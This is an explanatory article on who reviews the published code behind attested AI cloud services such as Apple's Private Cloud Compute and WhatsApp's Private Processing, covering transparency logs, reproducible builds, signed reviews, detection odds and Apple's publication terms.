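# Who reviews the published code behind attested AI services

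## What an attestation identifies and what it leaves to reviewers

Attested AI services are cloud services that run AI models on protected hardware and prove to each user's device which software will handle its request. Apple introduced one, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that need a larger model than a phone can run. Meta described a similar service for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in 2025. In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware.

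These services exist because a model has to read a request to answer it. End-to-end encryption, which stops a messaging service's operator from reading messages, would also stop the model from reading requests. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, gives this as a reason for building something new. An operator can promise to delete whatever it receives, but outsiders can't check this under ordinary cloud arrangements. Attestation partly solves this by giving the user's device proof of which software the server is running. Someone still has to examine the code to judge whether that software can be trusted with the data.

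### The path of one request

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced which features send data off an Apple device. They found that proofreading a text stays local, while summarising one goes to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) without any notice to the user. To summarise an email, for example, the device puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings, and a load balancer offers it a few servers, or nodes, that are likely to be free. Before the device encrypts anything for a node, it needs that node's attestation, a cryptographically signed statement in which the hardware certifies which software the node has loaded.

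Such a statement comes from hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or machine that can produce attestations and whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues) describes the usual design. The signing key is stored in fuses inside the processor, the manufacturer certifies it, and the signed statement can include a public key alongside the identity of the software. Only the attested environment should be able to decrypt what a device encrypts to that public key.

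An attestation identifies software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash. This is a short string computed from the software's bytes, and it changes if even one byte changes. The device looks for this string in a transparency log, a public record of software releases that the operator can add to but cannot alter without detection. Such logs commonly arrange their entries in a tree of hashes and publish a signed root. A device can then use a few intermediate hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to the log, without downloading the rest.

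Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the whole test in one line. With B for the server's software, m(B) for its measurement and L for the log, the device accepts the server if

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

which means that the attestation is valid and the measurement is on the list. Only then does an Apple device encrypt the request for that node and send it, by way of a third party's relay that sees the network address and not the contents. The node decrypts the request, runs the model and replies. If its software works as intended, it then deletes the data. The load balancer never holds a key that could open the request.

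WhatsApp's service follows the same order. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone checks the server's measurements against a third-party ledger while setting up the encrypted connection, before it sends any message. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security assessment that Meta commissioned, says Cloudflare keeps the ledger.

### What a match establishes

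*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists what a user can learn from an attestation: that the environment comes from the expected manufacturer and runs the expected program, that nobody has manipulated the software, and a few facts about the machine's configuration. It also states that attestation cannot detect vulnerabilities or backdoors in the components it covers. The privacy promise holds only if the whole trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software the promise depends on, behaves correctly. This base can include a lot of code. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component of the Google Cloud version as part of it, from the firmware through two layers of operating system to the application.

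A measurement also covers only the bytes that went into it. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar describes testing Venice, an AI service for which he had written a client program. He found a gateway that built its code at boot, using a persistent cache, where he would have expected a fixed binary with a measured hash. The attestation could be genuine and still not identify the exact code handling the prompts.

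A measurement identifies a binary image, the compiled software that the machine runs, whereas reviewers mostly prefer to read source code. A reproducible build connects the two by letting anyone compile the source and get exactly the published binary. Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC has no reproducible builds, and they also found that the live service differed from the source Apple had published. That source checks the signature on a token that devices send with each request, but the live service accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. A request still needed a second, valid token to get through. The signature check seems to exist but to be switched off, which nobody could have learned from the source alone.

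### A logging bug that passes every check

A well-meaning operator can easily break a privacy promise by logging. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15574* records a case in the vllm-orchestrator-gateway, a gateway for AI model servers. Its production binary wrote every authorisation header and the full text of every chat to persistent logs, where anyone with logging privileges could read them. The gateway is not known to have run in an attested service, but suppose an operator had put it into one.

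The operator compiles the server software, including the gateway, and enters its measurement in the transparency log. A server loads the image, and the hardware hashes exactly those bytes and signs the result. A phone verifies the signature, finds the measurement in the transparency log, and sends the user's message encrypted. Inside the protected environment, the gateway decrypts the message and, because of a bug in its code, writes it to a log that the operator's staff can open. Every cryptographic mechanism has worked, since the server is running the published software and the bug is part of that software. Publishing the source or making the build reproducible would not have changed the outcome for that user unless somebody had read the code and noticed the bug.

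Mistakes of this kind turn up in widely used software. Aikido (2025) reports that versions 0.8.3 to 0.9.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, can leak user data through their logs, and that version 0.9.1 fixes the problem. An attested service could plausibly use vLLM, since *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for such services, used it in its prototype.

Apple's 2024 announcement lists the same accident, in which a new version adds routine logging that captures sensitive data, among the weaknesses of ordinary cloud AI. To guard against it, PCC has no general-purpose logging mechanism, lets only log entries of a format fixed in advance leave a node, and discards the node's disk encryption keys at every reboot. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* identifies the program that filters outgoing logs and includes it among the components with published source.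 These defences make an accident less likely, but the filter is itself software, and a measurement can show that it is present but not that it catches everything it should. Deletion has the same weakness because, as Dittmar and colleagues note, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to erase a request it has decrypted.

Husain and Nguyen built a small working version of the deliberate case. They wrote two server programs that resized a photograph and sent it back, and entered the measurements of both in a model transparency log. One program kept nothing, while the other ran a training step on each picture and stored about 48 kilobytes of the result. For the kind of network they used, dividing the stored weight gradient by the stored bias gradient gives back the input, so the researchers could recover a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph almost exactly. Across 27 photographs, both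 programs passed the client's checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files. The client rejected the second program when the researchers removed it from the log, which showed that the checks were working.

The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. The researchers put the offending program on the approved list themselves, which in practice would take a careless or dishonest operator. The two programs also had different measurements, so a reviewer who obtained and read the second one could have caught it, though the client could not. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made the same distinction in a 2004 paper that Husain and Nguyen quote. They wrote that cryptography can certify which program is running, but that believing the program behaves well requires trusting its vendor.

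### From a recorded release to a reviewed one

People have to review the software if the device cannot evaluate it. A release passes through five stages before a user can rely on that review.

1. **Recorded.** The operator enters the release's measurement in a transparency log and can no longer deny having issued it.
2. **Made available.** Outsiders can obtain the binary image, the source code or both, and can confirm that what they hold corresponds to the recorded measurement.
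3. **Examined.** Someone competent studies the release, or at least the parts on which the privacy promise depends.
4. **Reported on in public.** The examiner publishes what they looked at, in which version, and what they found.
5. **Acted upon.** The operator repairs the flaws, and devices stop accepting the faulty release.

A release can stall at any stage. Recording it involves no judgement of its quality. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard for registries of signed statements about software, aims to guarantee that the statements are authentic and visible, but deliberately leaves others to interpret them. The last stage is also difficult, because a faulty release keeps its genuine log entry after the operator has fixed the flaw. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that a malicious host could keep running the old version. They suggest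 log entries that expire, or fresh proofs, perhaps daily, that no newer release has replaced the one in use.

A review can also lack a verifiable link to the earlier stages. Amazon published an audit of Nitro, the architecture beneath its cloud servers, but according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, the audit gives no technical guarantee that the designs reviewed match those in production. Although the reviewers were competent, a customer cannot verify that their report applies to the machine handling the data.

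Operators often use the word "verifiable", which covers the first two stages, recording and availability. In its 2024 announcement, Apple made "verifiable transparency" one of PCC's five core requirements, meaning that "security researchers must be able to verify the security and privacy guarantees" and confirm that the software in production is the software they inspected. An operator can meet this requirement by recording its releases and making them available, even if no researcher inspects them. Apple's accompanying commitments fit this reading. Two of them, a log of measurements and public binary images (which may follow the log entry by up to 90 days), provide recording and availability. The other two, research tools and rewards for important findings, make examination easier and better paid but cannot ensure that it happens. Apple kept the requirement when it extended PCC to Google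 Cloud in 2026.

Anyone who calls a release "verified" is claiming that the remaining stages have happened too. Users can't evaluate a review that stays private, and a published flaw that nobody repairs is a reason not to send the service their data. The claim should also include a version number and the scope of the review. Any change to the software produces a new measurement, and a reviewer who studied the log filter in March may know nothing about the model-serving code that shipped in April.

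### Who does the reviewing

The operator's staff are the first reviewers, since they see the code before release and can change it. Apple mentions several independent layers of internal review for the logs that leave a PCC node. Outsiders have to take such reviews largely on trust unless the operator publishes them.

Operators also pay outside firms to review their services. NCC Group's assessment of WhatsApp's message summaries took 115 person-days, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review, including one that could leave sensitive data in logs on the user's side. Academics choose their own questions and usually work with whatever the operator has released, as Dittmar and colleagues did when they analyzed Apple's client software. Bounty hunters look for flaws that qualify for a reward, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026)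 describes one in PCC's startup code that earned its finder $150,000. Customers sometimes check a service they depend on, as Bednar did with Venice's gateway.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* sorts human reviewers by their access to the code. First-party reviewers work for the code's owner, third-party reviewers receive special access, and community reviewers use what is public. It also distinguishes reviewers who report on a component's strengths and shortcomings from those who only raise an alarm when they find a bug. This second distinction affects what a lack of reported flaws means. A paid assessment normally states what the firm covered, so a clean result carries some information. If no bounty hunter has reported a flaw in a component, it may be sound, or nobody may have looked.

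Automated tools can do part of the review, even when the code is private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes an auditing program that runs under attestation and applies a published configuration of tests to the operator's source code. The tests may include code analysis, an AI reviewer and formal proofs. The program then issues a signed report that ties the verdicts to hashes of the source and the build settings. The reliability of a verdict would still depend on the tests in the configuration, and the audit would miss a logging bug if no test checked for it.

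## Arguments for publishing code that few users will read

Hardly anyone who asks a phone to summarise an email will read the server's code first, and few of those who tried could judge it. Researchers have argued that publishing the code still protects people who never look at it. One argument is that a permanent public record makes cheating risky for the operator. Another is that reviewers can publish signed findings, so users can rely on someone else's review.

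### Holding operators to account after a release

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) describe a user who trusts nobody. This user would have to download the source code with all its dependencies and build scripts, read everything for backdoors and bugs, compile it, and compare the result's hash with the one in the attestation. The researchers consider this impossible. Even expert reviews miss a lot, and critical vulnerabilities turn up in code, protocols and standards many years after people start using them. Cloud services also commonly update their code every week, and some updates contain urgent security patches. Holding back a patch until every user had read it would leave them all exposed to the flaw in the meantime.

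The proposed Code Transparency Service guarantees that people can check the code after using it, instead of expecting every user to check it first. The service is a transparency log that applies policies before it accepts an entry. A policy might require that a build uses authorised versions of its libraries, or that certain analysis tools have run on the code. It might also require the operator to deposit the build materials with someone else, so that they survive even if the operator deletes its own copy. Once the log accepts a release, it issues a receipt, a signed proof that the entry exists. The user's device asks for this receipt before it sends any data, but nobody needs to have read the code by then.

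The researchers test the design on an operator that spies on one customer, perhaps because a local authority has forced it to. The operator builds a variant of the server software that forwards this customer's messages to a third party, and presents it as a security update. The replies look the same, the hardware attests the variant correctly, and the operator's signature on it is genuine. But the customer's device also requires a receipt, so the operator has to enter the variant in the public log and can't remove it later. An auditor reviewing the update history, even years later, may find the variant and would then have signed evidence against the operator, which gives the operator a reason not to try this.

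Audits take substantial resources, so the researchers expect only a limited number of organisations to carry them out. They think this can be enough because all users share one log, so an audit that one organisation pays for benefits everybody. Recording releases takes fewer resources than auditing them. The researchers' prototype had about 3,500 lines of C++ and could register 1,550 entries per second, far more than any group of auditors could read.

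Microsoft (2025) announced a product based on this idea, Signing Transparency, in a post by Mark Russinovich, one of the seven researchers. It is now generally available, but Microsoft limits it to four of its own services: an attestation service, a service for storing keys, a ledger, and Signing Transparency itself. None of these runs AI models for users. In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, Russinovich (2026) promises customers and auditors that they can "audit at any time". His slides also list a confidential version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which is not among the four services. The log is also software that somebody has to review. In *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025), IOActive reports one medium-risk issue, which was resolved during the assessment.

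Microsoft explains in its instructions for auditors that verification checks the integrity of the logged statement, not the contents of the payload. An auditor who follows these instructions learns that the record is intact and that the running version matches it. Finding a backdoor would also require reading the code, and the deterrence argument depends on somebody doing that.

### A precedent from web certificates

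Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues modelled their proposal on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. By 2023 these logs held more than 10 billion certificates. Browser makers had also stopped trusting some certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, for breaking the rules.

A case from 2025 suggests how well such logs work when few people watch them. In May, a certificate authority called Fina issued unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's widely used internet directory service. Zhang (2025) made the certificates public on 3 September in *Incident Report*, and CyberInsider noted that this was months after they were issued. Cloudflare then searched for others, counted 12 in total, and admitted that it should have caught them earlier.

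The log worked as its designers intended. An outsider found the certificates, and Fina could not deny issuing them. But the discovery took more than three months, and the company with the best reason to look had missed the certificates. Finding them was also much easier than reviewing software. A certificate for somebody else's address is obviously wrong, and a program can search for it, whereas a backdoor in a server may look like ordinary code.

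### Adding signed reviews to the record

In *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, Ceren Kocaoğullar and seven co-authors propose that reviewers sign their findings and publish them in a log too. This can help users only if a component meets three conditions.

The framework's first condition is reviewability, which means that a reviewer can learn something about a component's security by inspecting it. Source code is best for this, and documentation and a change history help. Running a binary in a confined environment also counts, and the researchers give Apple's PCC as an example. Certifiability means that a reviewer can sign and publish a statement about the component. For an AI model that its owner keeps fine-tuning, the statement might cover the architecture but not the weights. Attestability means that users can confirm that a server is running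 the version the reviewer examined. Without it, a reviewer who missed a flaw could claim to have looked at different code. The framework assumes that the hardware is trustworthy, since there is no scalable way to check that a chip matches its design.

The framework's reporting reviewers sign a report of what they examined and found. Its alerting reviewers only flag bugs. They sign a notice giving each flaw's type, cause and likely impact, and later sign a second notice assessing the operator's repair. Users can therefore see whether an operator responded to a warning.

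The framework has three levels, which differ in who reviews the code.

| Level | Reviewers | What the operator provides | What users gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator's own staff | A signed endorsement of the binary's hash, valid for a limited time, in a log that someone else runs | The operator can't disown a release or secretly give one user a different binary |
| 2 | Also outside experts with special access | Source code and build instructions that reproduce the binary | Signed reviews from people outside the company |
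| 3 | Also anyone who is interested | Source code in public | More reviewers, with more varied skills and motives |

At level 1, a user's device only has to check that a valid endorsement exists. At the higher levels, the content of the reviews matters, because a signed review may be a warning. The researchers suggest that users could choose which reviewers to trust and let software apply that choice, as some Rust programmers already do with code from strangers.

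Urgent patches are again a problem at the higher levels, because waiting for an outside review leaves a known flaw open, while skipping the wait means running code that no outsider has seen. As a compromise, the framework lets the operator release the patch at once with a signed promise that an outside audit will follow by a certain date. Software can then check whether the audit has appeared. This is more definite than hoping somebody will eventually look, and it would suit AI services that change often.

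PCC doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. Its public binaries and partly public source resemble level 3, but it lacks reproducible builds. Level 2 requires those unless an independent build service certifies that the binary came from the source. The levels also don't specify how much of the code a reviewer must read or how skilled the reviewer must be, so two services at the same level could have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

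### When the risk of exposure deters an operator

The deterrence argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that someone exposes a cheating operator, L the operator's loss if this happens, and G its gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

Suppose an operator could gain $10 million by secretly keeping users' data and would lose $1 billion in business if the public found out. A chance of exposure above 1% should deter it. For a small company with only $50 million to lose, the chance should have to be above 20%. The argument is therefore stronger for Apple or Meta than for a start-up with little reputation to protect.

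Publishing code can raise p, the chance of detection, but L, the loss that follows, has to come from elsewhere, such as customers who leave, courts or regulators. If users don't react to news of a backdoor, even a perfect log won't deter anyone. The IETF's 2026 standard for logs of this type treats liability and damage to reputation as out of scope.

The inequality also assumes that the person who decides to cheat is the one who suffers the consequences. An employee who plants a backdoor weighs a private gain against a private punishment, and may not care much about the company's reputation. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues partly address this, since their log can help identify both the developer who wrote the dangerous code and the manager who approved it. An operator acting under a government order is harder to deter. Its gain from complying includes avoiding the penalty for refusal, and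 it may lose few customers if the public blames the government.

People might detect some cheating without reading the code. According to the framework, a special version for one user could leave traces in the log, such as a duplicate version number or an odd pattern of releases. This would raise p with little effort, although a careful operator could disguise the special version as a routine update.

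The threat of exposure doesn't deter accidental bugs like the one that copied chats into a gateway's logs, because engineers can't weigh the consequences of a bug they don't know about. It may lead the company to test its releases more carefully, an incentive the IETF standard mentions. Once a bug gets past the tests, though, users depend on somebody finding it.

### The chance of finding a flaw

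Suppose that outsiders examine 10% of a service's releases, and that someone who examines a release with a particular flaw notices it 30% of the time. Both numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. If the flaw is present in only one release, the chance of catching it is

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

or 3%. A flaw that lasts for 20 releases, which is about five months of weekly updates, gives reviewers more opportunities. It escapes only if they miss it every time, so the chance that somebody catches it is

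1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or about 46%. It would take 23 releases for the chance to pass one half.

This result assumes that the releases are independent, so each examination has a 30% chance of catching the flaw regardless of earlier ones. Real reviewers often share training and tools, and someone who overlooked a flaw in March may well overlook it again in April. In the extreme case, 30% of flaws are obvious to everyone who looks and the other 70% are invisible to all of them. The chance of catching a flaw over 20 releases is then 0.30 × (1 − 0.90²⁰), or about 26%, and it can never rise above 30% however long the flaw lasts. With these numbers, the true chance is probably between 26% and 46%. Reviewers who work in different ways would bring it closer to 46%, which is an argument for opening the code to everyone.

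One suggestion in the framework is that reviewers could save time by reading only the changes in each release. A flaw would then be visible only in the release that introduced it, and with these numbers the chance of catching it would stay at 3% even if the flaw stayed in the code for years. Reading only the changes works well if someone reads all of them rather than a random sample.

So far the calculation has covered only the time when a release is in service. If the binary then disappears, a flaw in one release has a 97% chance of never being found. Reviewers can return to the release later only if someone archives the binary itself, not just its measurement. Five rounds of review that each sample 10% of the archive would raise the chance of catching the flaw from 3% to about 14%, again assuming independence. Examining every archived release once would raise it to 30%, and perhaps higher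 if the later reviewers had better tools.

The table shows what these results would mean for an operator who is thinking of planting the flaw. The last column is 1 divided by the chance of discovery.

| Situation | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One release, reviewed only while in service | 3% | 33 |
| One release, five rounds covering 10% of the archive each | 14% | 7 |
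| One release, one review of everything in the archive | 30% | 3.3 |
| 20 releases, reviewers all have the same blind spots | 26% | 3.8 |
| 20 releases, independent reviews | 46% | 2.2 |

A dishonest operator can choose how long to cheat. If it wants one person's messages from one week, it needs only one release, and without an archive it faces a 3% chance of discovery. A full review of the archive would raise that chance to 30%, though this figure could be too high if deliberate flaws are harder to spot than accidental ones.

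Late discovery deters operators much more than it helps the people whose data leaked. An operator has to worry about exposure at any later time, but a user wants the flaw found before they send anything private. With the same numbers, if a user sends a message during a flaw's first week, there is at most a 3% chance that a reviewer catches the flaw that week. An audit five years later can't undo the leak, though the user might learn from it what happened.

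### Who pays for the audit

Someone has to pay for the reviews in these calculations. Suppose that an audit costs $200,000 and is worth $1 to each of a million users. Together they would gain five times what it costs, but each user does best by waiting for someone else to pay, which is known as the free-rider problem. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues present it as an advantage of a shared log that one audit benefits all users, but this also explains why there may be too few audits. Operators hesitate as well, and according to the framework, openness costs money while the returns are unclear.

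The usual reply is that users don't have to organise themselves as long as a few people have their own reasons to read the code. The framework lists academics who want publications, bounty hunters who want rewards, and competitors who want to expose a rival's weaknesses. Companies that buy a service may also want to check what they are paying for.

Mike Bursell of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, believes that a company could make a living by verifying attestations for others, according to *Transparency has value*, a blog post about the firmware that cloud companies supply. Such a company could spread the cost by doing the work once and selling the result to many customers. The post also recommends that cloud providers announce new firmware, with its source and measurement, well before they start using it, so that auditors have time to report flaws. It acknowledges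 that providers sometimes have to act quickly, as happened in 2023 with a firmware vulnerability called BlackLotus.

Large customers can also benefit from published source without auditing all of it. The post gives the example of a component whose version 1.1 adds a feature that introduces a bug. The maker announces the bug and tells everyone to move to version 1.2. A customer still on version 1.0 can look at the code, see that the bug isn't there, and avoid a hurried update. Without the source, the customer would have to rely on the maker to say which versions were affected.

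These replies are more convincing for cloud infrastructure than for consumer AI. A bank that spends millions on cloud services can afford an auditor and can threaten to go elsewhere. Someone who uses an AI feature on a phone has little money at stake and no contract to negotiate. Most review of consumer services falls to academics or to people the operator pays through audits and bounties. Operators and academics choose what to examine for their own reasons, so a dull component that handles private data could go unread even if a lot of other code were reviewed.

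### Whether users value a review

If users preferred services that outsiders had reviewed, operators would have a commercial reason to pay for openness. Kocaoğullar and her co-authors tested this in an online study of non-experts. They recruited 817 participants between August and November 2024 and analysed the answers of 758.

Each participant watched a video about protected hardware and the people who review it, then saw six imaginary virtual assistant apps. Each app needed a different type of personal data, such as medical records, passwords or financial information. The researchers told participants, at random, that the app's system had been reviewed by the developer's own experts, by outside experts with special permission, by experts from the wider software community, or by nobody. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would be using the app and how confident they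 were that it would keep their data safe.

The study had two versions, each given to roughly half of the participants. The low-detail version compared the system to a safe, then tested participants' understanding with three true-or-false questions. The high-detail version added about a minute of explanation, including how the protection can fail, and asked ten multiple-choice questions.

In both versions, people were least comfortable with apps that nobody had reviewed. Participants given little detail were most comfortable with authorised outside experts, and rated the developer's staff and the wider community about equally. With more detail, comfort rose at each level, and the community came first. Three quarters of the participants given more detail preferred community review to authorised outside experts, compared with about half of those given little. For medical records and passwords,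 the three kinds of reviewer scored about the same. For financial data, both groups reversed their general preference between outside experts and the community.

Many participants explained their ratings in their own words, and the researchers found 286 of these answers informative. In 60% of them, people talked about objectivity, often saying that a company's own staff had a conflict of interest. Thirteen percent thought that more reviewers would find more problems.

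The answers also showed that 18% of participants in the low-detail group believed reviewers could see or change users' personal data, although the video had said they couldn't. To these participants, letting everyone review the code sounded like giving everyone access to their data. Another 11% mistakenly thought that authorised outside experts had better access or were the only real experts. The longer explanation reduced the first misconception to 6% and eliminated the second.

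The researchers conclude that better explanations make people more comfortable with open review. This is plausible, but they also changed how they described the reviewers between the two versions. The low-detail version said that outside experts had "exclusive access to the code" and, for community review, that the system was publicly available. The high-detail version dropped both phrases. Some of the shift towards community review may come from the new wording rather than better understanding.

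The study measured how comfortable people said they would be sharing data with imaginary apps, not whether they would choose such apps in real life or whether anyone had checked any code. Participants also heard that a review had already taken place, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel about public code that nobody has examined. An operator who publishes code could benefit from the same goodwill if users assume somebody has read it.

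A later study casts some doubt on how much explanations can achieve. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 people. The most helpful ones used plain language and named specific attacks that the hardware prevents, but even these had little effect on whether people were willing to use the technology or felt their data would be safe. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, because McCall and colleagues varied how the hardware was explained, not who had reviewed the system. Only four of the 36 existing explanations they collected from company websites, the media and elsewhere mentioned checking that the supporting software is the expected code.

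## What operators publish and on what terms

Outsiders can review only what an operator makes available to them. For Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on its own servers, Apple gives the public measurements, binaries, some source code and a test environment, each subject to conditions. Google publishes the measurements of its comparable service and shows the code to auditors. The company sol pbc publishes the recipe for building its server software and a list of the service's weaknesses.

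A reviewer who has only measurements can count releases but has no code to read. Binaries and source code provide that code. With a test environment, the reviewer can also see how the software handles a request, at least under test conditions.

### Apple's binaries and the 90-day rule

In 2024 Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build of PCC, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables.

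Apple can publish the image after a release enters service. Its deadline is 90 days after the release enters the log, or once "relevant software updates are available", whichever is sooner. If Apple logs a release on 1 March, the image is due by 30 May, or around 20 March if an iPhone update that day counts as relevant. The announcement doesn't define a relevant update or give a number of days for publishing the image after one, so 90 days is the only firm limit.

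Apple calls publication an enforceable guarantee, because devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. This enforces the listing, but the phone doesn't check whether the matching image is available to download yet. If Apple missed its deadline for publishing the image, phones would presumably keep sending requests. Until Apple publishes it, a PCC server can process people's data with software that nobody outside Apple has been able to examine, except anyone Apple gave early access. An operator that replaced its software every few weeks could retire each release before its image was due.

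The image includes unencrypted copies of sepOS and iBoot, which Apple had not provided for any earlier platform. The first is the operating system of the Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple chip that guards cryptographic keys, and the second starts the main operating system. Both are still compiled code, but researchers can analyse them without first having to break their encryption.

The rest of the image also takes work to understand. Dittmar and colleagues note that the binaries have no symbols, the labels that name functions and variables. A reviewer who finds a function that copies a user's prompt has to work out its purpose from the machine instructions.

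### The source code and its licence

Apple also promised to publish some of PCC's security-critical source code from time to time. In October 2024 Apple put the first release on GitHub and named four projects in it:

- **CloudAttestation** builds a server's attestations and checks them.
- **Thimble** includes the program on the user's device that uses CloudAttestation to decide whether to trust a server.
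- **splunkloggingd** filters the logs that leave a server.
- **srd_tools** contains the tools for running PCC software on a Mac.

The first two let a reviewer read both sides of the attestation check. The repository also contains code from outside these four projects. Dittmar and colleagues cite its source code for CloudBoard, which checks tokens on the server. Sentry's researcher cites published source code for the program that sets up a server at startup.

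The repository is still small. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* listed its size as 1.49 megabytes, most of it in Swift, Apple's programming language. By then, 75 GitHub users had made their own copies.

The code is public but not open source in the usual sense, because people can't freely reuse and share it. Apple provides it under a limited-use licence for deeper analysis of PCC, and the repository's introduction restricts its purpose to security research and verification. When Apple released the code, the programmer Saagar Jha described the terms as a limited 90-day licence in a comment quoted on Michael Tsai's blog. Jha also thought the terms might conflict with GitHub's rules, which require that other users be able to view public code and copy it within the site.

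Apple licenses corecrypto, its cryptography library, for 90 days after download. During that time, people may make a reasonable number of copies, compile them and run them inside their own organisation, but only on devices they own or control and only to verify that the software is secure and works correctly. Jha's description suggests that the PCC licence is similar, though its details may differ.

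A 90-day licence would be long enough for a focused review, but less suited to keeping the archives that make late discovery possible. Someone comparing this year's source with a copy from three years ago might no longer have permission to use the old copy. They could download that version again only if Apple still offered it.

Apple attaches terms to some of its supporting documents too. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), an Ernst & Young report on how the company prepares PCC servers, asks readers who don't accept its conditions to close the document.

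### Testing PCC software on a Mac

The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) is a set of tools for running PCC's server software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Apple first gave it to auditors and selected researchers, then released it to the public in October 2024. Anyone with a Mac that has an Apple processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory can use it.

A researcher who wants to know whether a release could leak prompts through its logs would start by listing the releases and checking that the transparency log is consistent. They would then download the binaries for one release and start it in the virtual machine. Next, they could send a prompt containing an invented word to a demonstration model and search everything that leaves the virtual machine for that word. With a debugger, they could pause the software partway through the request and see which programs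 held the prompt in memory. They could also modify the software, perhaps to make one program crash while handling the prompt, and check whether the error report carried the word out of the virtual machine.

Apple has since added more tools to its guide. A copy of the guide's contents page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published policies, lists a "research variant" of the software for deeper study. It also lists shadow tunnelling, in which researchers replace the applications on PCC's compute servers with stand-ins they control to test how the rest of the system responds when an application misbehaves.

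The software in the VRE is close to what runs on a server. Programs that run on top of the kernel, the core of the operating system, are identical. Apple adapted the kernel and the startup process to work in a virtual machine. A simulated Secure Enclave replaces the physical one, and the virtual machine uses the Mac's graphics processor to run the model.

A logging bug in an ordinary program should therefore show up in the VRE if the test triggers it. Sentry's researcher found the 2026 flaw in PCC's startup code this way. A kernel flaw is less certain to appear, since Apple's changes could hide it. Those changes could also introduce a flaw that the real servers don't have.

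Tests on a demonstration model can also miss leaks, because a production model may handle longer requests or call on services that the demonstration model never uses. Dittmar and colleagues could not use the VRE to measure the production model's accuracy, so they sent their questions to the live service. They used access tokens from several devices in their laboratory because Apple cut off each token after about 1,000 requests in a day.

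A single Mac can't reproduce the whole service either. The guide's contents page describes an agent that coordinates work across several PCC servers, and servers that check one another's attestations for the user's device. A Mac also lacks the servers' physical protections. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and later issues a certificate for its keys. A Mac has no such certificate, so users' phones wouldn't send it anything.

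Settings can also make the live service behave differently from a test. According to the guide's contents page, operators can change some of a PCC server's properties while it runs. Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service skipped a signature check that appears in the published source. Such a change might explain this, though they don't establish the cause. Someone testing the same software with the check turned on would have seen it reject a forged token.

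If a researcher running an unmodified release in the VRE finds a leak, the real service very probably has the same leak. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it applies only to the requests, settings and model tested.

### PCC in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced a version of PCC for Google's data centres. It is meant for some of the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use software tools. The models come from a collaboration in which Apple drew on the technology behind Google's Gemini. PCC still runs on Apple's own servers as well, and InfoQ (2026) describes the change as an expansion rather than a migration.

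The new version is harder for outsiders to review because more companies supply its parts. Apple designs the chips and operating system for its own PCC servers. The servers in Google's data centres combine NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with the TDX trusted execution environment, and Google's Titan security chip. Since all of their software belongs to the trusted computing base, reviewers would need to see Google's code as well as Apple's.

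Apple added protections for this arrangement. It keeps a record of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, and it can add to that record but not secretly alter it. If a component could be used to steal data, its attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A separate protected virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the attested keys. These measures should make it harder for one careless or dishonest supplier to expose users, but outsiders need access to the system to confirm that the measures work.

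Apple and Google promised the following for that purpose:

- Apple will publish all binaries, as it does for its own servers.
- Apple will provide public research tools.
- Researchers will get access to live PCC servers in a research mode, through Apple's bounty programme.
- Apple will update the PCC Security Guide and give details of the research programme later in 2026.
- The software that runs the physical machines, called the host stack, will be open source. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google engineered it together so that outsiders could inspect and verify the system.

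The live servers could remove some of the VRE's limits, since researchers would be testing the actual hardware. But access may be less open. Anyone with a suitable Mac can use the VRE, while somebody has to allocate time on a live server, and Apple may choose who gets it. Apple already chooses among applicants when it lends special iPhones to security researchers. It didn't explain in its June post who will qualify for the live servers.

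An open-source host stack would give reviewers more freedom than Apple's terms for its own servers do. Open-source licences normally let people keep, change and share the code indefinitely, so a reviewer could build an archive without a 90-day limit.

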